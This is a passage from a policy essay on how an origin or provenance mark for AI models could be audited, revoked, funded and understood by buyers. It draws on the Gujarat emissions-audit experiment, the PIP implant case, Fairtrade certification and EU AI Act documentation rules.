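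The factories also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories presumably now expected to be caught.

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence, though not from a randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, Gujarat already had limits on auditors' workloads, compulsory rotation and the threat of being struck off, and none of these had stopped auditors from inventing readings for the factories that paid them.

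### Eight visits by appointment

Honest auditors can also fail if the company knows what they will look at. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. EU law required an approved outside body to assess its quality system before it could sell them, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do this. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times, always by appointment, and never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

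PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone, which it hid before the visits. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to act on signs that something was wrong.

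The EU had already begun to change the rules. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The 2017 medical devices regulation made them compulsory at least once every five years and also required certifiers to test product samples.

An AI certifier that only read descriptions of how a developer checks its data would repeat TÜV Rheinland's mistake. Comparing a developer's declared training with its cloud provider's chip-hours is like reading PIP's invoices, and replaying part of the run is like testing an implant. Auditing a training run also depends less on surprise visits. Once the developer has published hashes of its data and checkpoints, knowing the audit date helps it little, as long as it can't predict which parts of the run the auditor will replay.

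### AI auditing at the end of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

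In December the White House added deadlines to the pledges. By 31 December, each company is to form a team that monitors the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

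None of these commitments concerns where a model or its data came from, so a company could meet them all with a model trained on pirated books. As the commitment is worded, each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. These auditors may do better, since large firms have reputations to lose, but nobody has yet announced random assignment of auditors or a second team to repeat their work. The accord could still help an origin mark indirectly, because an auditor who already has access to a developer's systems could check its training records for much less than a newcomer could.

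The UK has concentrated on building a market for auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies that offered AI assurance in the country in 2024, together worth about £1 billion to the economy. But independent specialists are a relatively small part of that market, and the roadmap acknowledges that they face many barriers. It describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. That description would cover checks on a model's origins, although it doesn't mention them.

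Others want audits to state how thorough they were. Accountants already distinguish *limited assurance*, which roughly means that the auditor noticed nothing wrong, from *reasonable assurance*, for which the auditor has tested enough to say that the accounts are right. In January 2026 AVERI, an institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI's levels concern safety and security practices, but the idea suits origins at least as well:

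| Level | What the auditor has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read the developer's records and checked that they are consistent |
| 2 | Also confirmed licences with publishers and chip-hours with the cloud provider |
| 3 | Also replayed randomly chosen parts of the training run |

A shopper might ignore the number, but a hospital's purchasing team could write it into a contract.

### What Gujarat's system would need for AI

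An AI scheme could copy the experiment fairly closely. Developers would pay into a fund, the certifier would assign accredited auditors at random, and a second auditor would repeat a fifth of the audits. If each report had a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

These repeat checks could be more conclusive than the ones in Gujarat. A factory's emissions change from week to week, so two honest readings can differ. If a training run can be reproduced exactly, two honest auditors who replay the same segment get the same hash. Licences are less clear-cut, but a second auditor could look up the same few hundred documents and compare their answers with the first auditor's.

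The certifier could also test its auditors with planted errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. With the developer's consent, the certifier could add fifty documents with forged licences to the auditor's copy of the dataset. If the auditor found none of them, they probably hadn't checked the licences.

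Other parts are harder to copy because there are few large developers. FLOCERT has thousands of customers and can afford to lose any one. If six developers paid most of an AI certifier's costs, losing one might cut its income by a sixth, and each developer would know that. Assigning auditors at random is also less effective when there are only a handful of audit firms, several of which may want to sell consulting to the same developers. The certifier should therefore exclude any firm that has recently worked for the developer, even if that leaves only two or three to choose from.

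A second auditor also makes secrecy harder, because more outsiders have access to the data. A developer might accept this if both teams worked on its premises and took away only hashes and a list of findings. The public could not then judge any individual audit, but the certifier could publish how often each audit firm's findings disagreed with the repeat checks without revealing anything about any developer's data.

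AI products may also change too quickly for the certifier to audit each model fully before it is marked. Cursor released a successor to Composer 2 after two months. On FLOCERT's timetable for traders, a certificate for Composer 2 could have arrived five months after the successor. The certifier would therefore have to approve the developer's way of working once a year and let each new model carry a provisional mark as soon as the developer filed a signed record of the training run. It could then check a random selection of those models in depth. Some false claims would stand for a few months, but if the certifier waited for full audits, it would mostly certify models that nobody uses any more.

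### Suspending a developer

Fairtrade's rules on suspension are meant to protect the suspended company's trading partners. Under Fairtrade's standard for traders, a suspended trader has to fulfil its existing Fairtrade contracts. It can't sign contracts with new partners, and its new contracts with each existing partner can cover at most half of the previous year's volume. Decertification is stricter, since it cancels even signed contracts. But goods that changed hands before decertification stay Fairtrade, such as coffee that was already on board the ship when the exporter lost its certificate.

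The limit on volume would have little effect on a model that anyone can download. A more practical version would stop a suspended developer from putting the mark on new models or signing up new customers under it. Existing customers could keep using their certified models while the certifier investigated, and a public register would show the suspension.

The rule about the ship makes sense for coffee because somebody will drink it within a year or so. A model doesn't get used up, so if a certifier accepted every copy sold before decertification, a false claim about the data could stay in circulation for as long as the model did.

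The reason for the withdrawal also matters more than it does for coffee. A developer might lose its certificate because it stopped paying or refused an audit of its latest model. An earlier model's training data hasn't changed, so if the certifier checked it properly at the time, the claim about it is still true. If the certifier finds that the claim was false, it was false for every copy from the start. A register therefore needs at least three statuses for certificates that are no longer valid, which are lapsed, suspended, and withdrawn because the claim was false. Fairly Trained's list has none of these.

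### When the data claim proves false

Suppose Larch-70B has a mark certifying that its training data was licensed, and the certifier then discovers two million pirated books in the training set. By then, thousands of companies have downloaded the weights, and some have sold fine-tuned versions. The certifier could respond in several ways.

The simplest remedy is an *expiry date*. If every certificate lasts a year, a false one runs out within that year, even for a deployer that never checks the register. But if the problem is discovered at a random point in the term, the false claim stands for another six months on average. Honest developers also have to renew certificates for finished models that haven't changed, and some won't bother. So expiry works better as a backstop than as the main remedy.

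A *public revocation list* works much faster. The certifier publishes the hash of Larch-70B's weights, with a date and a reason, in an append-only log, and a deployer's software checks the log whenever it loads a model. Browsers check website certificates in a similar way. But a fine-tuned or quantised copy has a different hash, so the software can match it to the revoked model only if the copy's maker registered Larch-70B as its parent. Software can trace all registered descendants automatically, while the certifier would have to search for unregistered ones by comparing weights.

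If a company fine-tuned Larch-70B on licensed medical textbooks, its claim about the textbooks is still true, and it loses only the claim that all the model's ancestors used licensed data. This is hard on a company that did nothing wrong, but it can't keep a claim that is now known to be false.

*Retraining* is the only remedy that changes the model. Larch would remove the books and repeat the run, which would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or some $9 million if a chip costs $2 an hour. Everyone who had built on the old version would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new one. A certifier can't order retraining, but it can refuse to restore the mark until it happens. Governments can sometimes order such remedies. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. But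 even a government can't easily delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

FLOCERT offers a milder option that could carry over to AI. If a trader could not buy a product as Fairtrade, FLOCERT may let it certify the purchase up to twelve months later, provided it pays the producers the price difference and the premium. Larch could likewise license the books afterwards. That would be reasonable if Larch had relied on a dataset with a wrong licence label and the publishers agreed. It would be a bad rule for deliberate piracy, because a developer could take whatever it liked and pay only if someone noticed. Paying later also couldn't repair a breach of privacy, since the hospital's patients may not want to sell their data at all.

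| Remedy | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Every copy, including those on machines that are offline | A false claim can stand until the date |
| Revocation list | Exact copies, and descendants with a registered parent | Somebody has to check the list |
| Retraining | Copies made from the new version | It costs as much as the original run, and the old copies remain |
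| Paying afterwards | The suppliers who went unpaid | It doesn't help where people would have refused |

The certifier could deal with most cases at little cost by publishing a list of revoked certificates with the reasons, and by having certificates expire after a year or two. It could demand retraining where the developer lied or the data was dangerous or private. Deployers would still have to decide what to do with a model whose certificate was revoked. A hospital might reasonably keep using a model trained on pirated novels until it found a replacement, but switch a model off the same day if it had been trained on stolen patient records.

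### Paying without controlling

All these checks cost money, and each likely payer has an interest in the result. Developers are the obvious source of funds, but they also have the most to gain from a friendly auditor. A system like Gujarat's would make it safer to take their money, because the fee is fixed in advance, a common fund pays the auditor, and the developer can't dismiss an auditor it dislikes. Credit rating agencies have moved a little in this direction. Duflo and colleagues recount that in 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to payment up front, so that an issuer could no longer withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating.

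Fairtrade traders pay FLOCERT directly, but they can't switch to a more lenient certifier, because only FLOCERT can give them a Fairtrade certificate. There is still a conflict of interest, because Fairtrade's organisations earn licence fees on products sold under the mark and Fairtrade International owns FLOCERT. Losing a big chocolate company would therefore hurt both the standard-setter and the certifier. An AI scheme could avoid this by giving the standard-setter no share in the certifier and no income that rises with sales.

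Buyers have better incentives, since they want to know the truth. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. But a buyer who pays for an audit can't easily stop other buyers from benefiting, so each would prefer to let someone else pay. Large buyers, such as governments and hospital groups, could share the cost by adding a small levy to their AI contracts. Suppose a scheme audited 20 models a year at $300,000 each and repeated a fifth of the audits. It would need $7.2 million a year, which a 0.1% levy would raise from $7.2 billion of purchases.

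Governments could also fund the certifier, but they may then want to direct it. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, had begun giving the White House informal reports. A grant fixed for five years would give ministers less leverage than one they renew annually. Foundations could pay for the launch, as the Forum on Information and Democracy proposed, but probably not for decades of audits.

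The safest arrangement would probably be for developers to pay for the routine audits through the common fund, and for buyers or governments to pay a separate agency for the repeat checks. A developer that influenced the first auditor would still face a second one whose income didn't depend on that developer.

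## What deployers and consumers see, and whether they act on it

Consumers and deployers would use a mark on an AI system differently. Someone choosing a chatbot app would see a symbol beside its name and might look at it for a second or two. A hospital's purchasing team could open the record behind the symbol, question the seller about it and refuse to sign the contract. Most experiments on labels study consumers.

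### The label on the coffee bin

The best evidence that shoppers act on a fair trade label comes from *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015), which reports two experiments in 26 stores of a large American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. Both used the two best-selling certified coffees sold loose from bins. In the first experiment, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins. The other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the brand name, because any new label can attract attention. After four weeks the stores swapped labels.

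Sales of the two coffees were almost 10% higher when they carried the Fair Trade label. The true effect may be larger, because some regular customers could have known that one of the coffees was certified even when its bin didn't show it.

In the second experiment, the stores raised the price by a dollar per pound and put up a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. The $11.99 coffee sold about as well at $12.99 as it had before, but sales of the $10.99 coffee fell by 30% when it went up to $11.99. It had been one of only two loose coffees at $10.99, so its buyers probably cared more about price than most, and many switched to cheap coffee without the label.

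Surveys had suggested that buyers would be more generous. Hainmueller and colleagues cite one from 2006 in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee. People like to give answers that reflect well on them, which matters for research on AI labels because nearly all of it relies on what people say.

### Labels on imaginary products

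In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. Participants wanted such labels more for high-stakes uses, such as hiring, than for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music.

Later experiments measured how labels affect people's opinions. The largest of three in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) had 846 participants, nearly all living in the UK. Some read about an imaginary AI system that a panel of experts had certified as trustworthy, and others read about the same system without a certificate. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to use it was 4.04 with the certificate and 3.40 without. The effect did not clearly depend on how high the stakes were.

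Everyone also rated a second system that had no certificate. People who had seen a certified system rated the second one 3.03 on average, while the others rated it 3.32. A mark could therefore hurt uncertified competitors, including those that had done nothing wrong.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a graded traffic-light label on imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. The 100 participants placed more trust in products with better grades and thought they were worth more money. They rated unlabelled products about the same as products with the middle grade.

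These two results seem to conflict because the participants had different information. De Almeida and colleagues told people that the second system had no certificate. Sellers rarely advertise that a product is uncertified, so shoppers in an ordinary app store would probably give unmarked products the benefit of the doubt, at least while the mark was new.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels didn't change trust, and another suggesting that labels stop helping once people consider a system trustworthy.

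A label may change people's opinions without changing their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Labels warning of this reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people.

### What people take a mark to mean

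People often assume that a label's standards are stricter than they are. Respondents to a survey described in an Extension Foundation guide to food labels overestimated the standards of every ethical label they were asked about. Farm Forward, a group that campaigns against factory farming, surveyed 1,219 American consumers and concluded that a significant minority were confused about what animal-welfare labels guarantee, according to Faunalytics' *Welfare Labels Are Confusing U.S. Consumers*. Farm Forward is critical of the labels it asked about, but its finding is consistent with the other survey.

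No study seems to have tested whether shoppers understand mass balance, under which a marked chocolate bar may contain no certified cocoa. The closest parallel is the carbon-neutral label. A company can earn one by cutting its own emissions or by paying for cuts elsewhere, and the economist Ozdemir Oluk, who studied such labels with 1,339 British tea drinkers, points out that they don't show how much of each the company did. The EU has adopted rules against environmental claims that rely on paying for cuts elsewhere, while British guidance recommends disclosing the split. If an AI scheme allowed mass balance, it should at least follow the British approach. Its label could accurately say "supports licensed data" but not "trained on licensed data", since a marked model might not have been trained on any.

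A mark about data could also make people think that the system is safe or accurate. De Almeida and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and Sundar, which found that labels increased users' trust in an AI system by signalling that its data was credible. A developer that keeps good records may be careful in other ways too, but a medical assistant trained entirely on licensed textbooks from the 1980s would qualify for a mark about consent and still give dangerous advice. Pfeuffer adds that people often assume, without good reason, that safeguards already exist for AI in areas such as healthcare.

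The wording of the mark can encourage these mistakes. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable" on user evaluation and technology acceptance*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found that calling the AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable" made little difference, except that people were more likely to think it cared about their wellbeing. Standard-setters for an origin mark should therefore avoid "trustworthy" and "responsible" and print the claim itself, such as "Training data licensed", beside the symbol.

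### What EU law lets a company demand

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give information directly to companies that build on it, so they don't have to rely on a symbol. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that these companies must receive, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The developer must also tell them the "type and provenance" of the data and how it was curated, but the list doesn't mention compute.

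The duty is owed to the company that builds the AI system. A hospital that developed its own assistant on top of Larch-70B would normally count as the builder. A hospital that bought a finished assistant would not, so its contract would have to require the seller to pass the information on.

A voluntary code of practice for developers includes a form for recording all this, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Ticks beside each item show who is entitled to see it:

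| Item | Companies building on the model | Regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Base models it was developed from | Yes | Yes |
| Where the data came from | Broad categories, such as web crawling or user data | Also how the developer obtained it, and the rights to data from third parties |
| How the developer cleaned the data | In general terms | In general terms |
| Amount of data | No | Yes |
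| Hash or web address that identifies the model | No | Yes, where available |
| Computing and energy used in training | No | Yes |

The line on base models is valuable because any company building on Composer 2 would have learned from it that the model came from Kimi K2.5. It is less clear why only regulators should get the hash, since it doesn't reveal how the developer made the model, and buyers need it to check that they have the right model. The form has no line for the location of the computers.

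There are two large exceptions. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a developer can withhold details about its data. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that models under free and open-source licences are exempt from this duty unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as a systemic risk.

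The Commission has been able to enforce both this duty and the duty to publish a summary since August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models, order corrections and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

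A company that doesn't get the information it is owed can now complain to the European Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It may hesitate to do so, because it would be reporting the supplier its product depends on. Two of the AI Office's three routes for reporting breaches also require complainants to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

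EU rules will give deployers of high-risk AI systems their own rights against the companies that sell those systems, including, where appropriate, a right to relevant information about the training data. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### Symbol, grade or record

A mark could give every deployer access to a record, regardless of what the law entitles it to. The standards group MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) is attempting such a record with its AI Passport project. In September 2026 MPAI was still preparing its call for technologies, which invites proposals for how a standard should work. For now, a scheme would have to build its record from existing formats, such as AI bills of materials and the Commission's form.

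The standard-setter also has to choose what appears on the product. The Forum on Information and Democracy preferred a yes-or-no mark, but Pfeuffer prefers a graded label, because the absence of a yes-or-no mark is ambiguous. In a voluntary scheme, though, nobody has to display a bad grade. Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabelled products like middling ones, so a seller expecting a bad grade would do better with no label. A single grade for origins would also have to combine the data, the compute and the developer's identity, so a buyer couldn't tell which of them had lowered it.

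A scannable code on the mark can link to a detailed record. Consumers may not want that detail. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, worried that technical measurements would overwhelm users or fail to interest them. But a purchasing team has the time and motive to read the record, and its software could read it every day.

The best design is probably a yes-or-no symbol with its claim in words and a code that opens the record. The grades would go in the record, where each line could show how strong the evidence for it was. Three would be enough:

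- *Declared*: the company says so, and nobody has checked.
- *Audited*: somebody independent has examined evidence, usually a sample.
- *Proved*: the deployer's own software can check the line, using a hash, a signature or an attestation.

Suppose a small company, Alder Health, fine-tunes Larch-70B to draft the letters that patients take home from hospital, and sells the result as an online service called Alder Notes. Its record might look like this:

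| Line | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Larch-70B, by Larch Labs | Audited: the certifier compared the weights |
| Base model's data | 15 trillion tokens, all licensed | Audited: publishers confirmed a random sample of licences, and an auditor replayed 300 segments of the run |
| Base model's compute | 4.4 million chip-hours in Finland | Audited: the cloud provider's billing records agree |
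| Teacher models | None | Declared |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 letters from two Finnish hospitals | Audited: both hospitals confirmed the agreement |
| Data workers | 60 nurses, who rated draft letters for €30 an hour | Declared |
| Fine-tuning compute | 35 chip-hours in Ireland | Declared |
| Model now in service | Hash of the weights | Proved: the server's attestation covers them |
| Certificate | Valid until 30 November 2027 | Proved: signed entry in the certifier's public log |
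| Not assessed | Accuracy, safety and bias | None |

A hospital that wanted to avoid pirated books would look at the second line, and might ask how large an omission the replay could have missed. A hospital that cared about the nurses would ask Alder for payslips. The line on teachers would read "declared" for almost any model, because no test can show that a model had no teacher. A buyer shouldn't hold that against Alder in particular. The line about the model in service is marked as proved, but even that proof depends on the chip maker's keys. The last line is meant to correct the most likely misreading, so the certifier should not let sellers leave it out.

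### Public buyers and small developers

Governments and public hospitals could create demand for the mark by asking for it in their tenders. EU law limits how they can do this, partly because of a dispute over Max Havelaar coffee. In 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland invited bids to supply its coffee machines and offered points for ingredients with the Max Havelaar label or an organic label. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a public buyer may give points for fair trade, but ruled that the province should have listed the criteria behind the labels and accepted other proof that a product met them.

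The EU's 2014 procurement directive made this easier. A public buyer may require a particular label if independent parties set its criteria openly and all the criteria concern the product or service being bought. The buyer must still accept equivalent labels, and other proof from a bidder that had no chance to get the label in time. A mark about a model's data and training run would fit these rules well. The Forum on Information and Democracy's broader mark might not, because some of its criteria, such as those on who makes decisions at the company, concern the seller more than the system.

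Requiring certification would be unwise at first, because there might be no certified product to buy. A hospital could instead give a bid points for each line of the record that is audited or proved. Sellers would then benefit from improving the record one line at a time.

Small developers would struggle most with the cost. If a full audit costs $300,000, that is 15% of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 million, but only 0.015% for a company like Cursor, which earns $2 billion. The coffee experiment suggests that a small developer whose customers shop on price can't simply pass the cost on to them. A developer without the mark may lose trust to certified rivals, as the second system did in de Almeida and colleagues' experiment.

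But a company like Alder needs much less than a full audit. If Larch-70B is already certified, the certifier only has to check what Alder added. Rerunning all of the fine-tuning would take 35 chip-hours, or about $70 at $2 an hour, so nearly all the cost would be the auditor's time. A developer that trains its own model from scratch can't save money this way, but the scheme could base that developer's fee on revenue, as Fairly Trained does, and use larger companies' fees to cover the difference.
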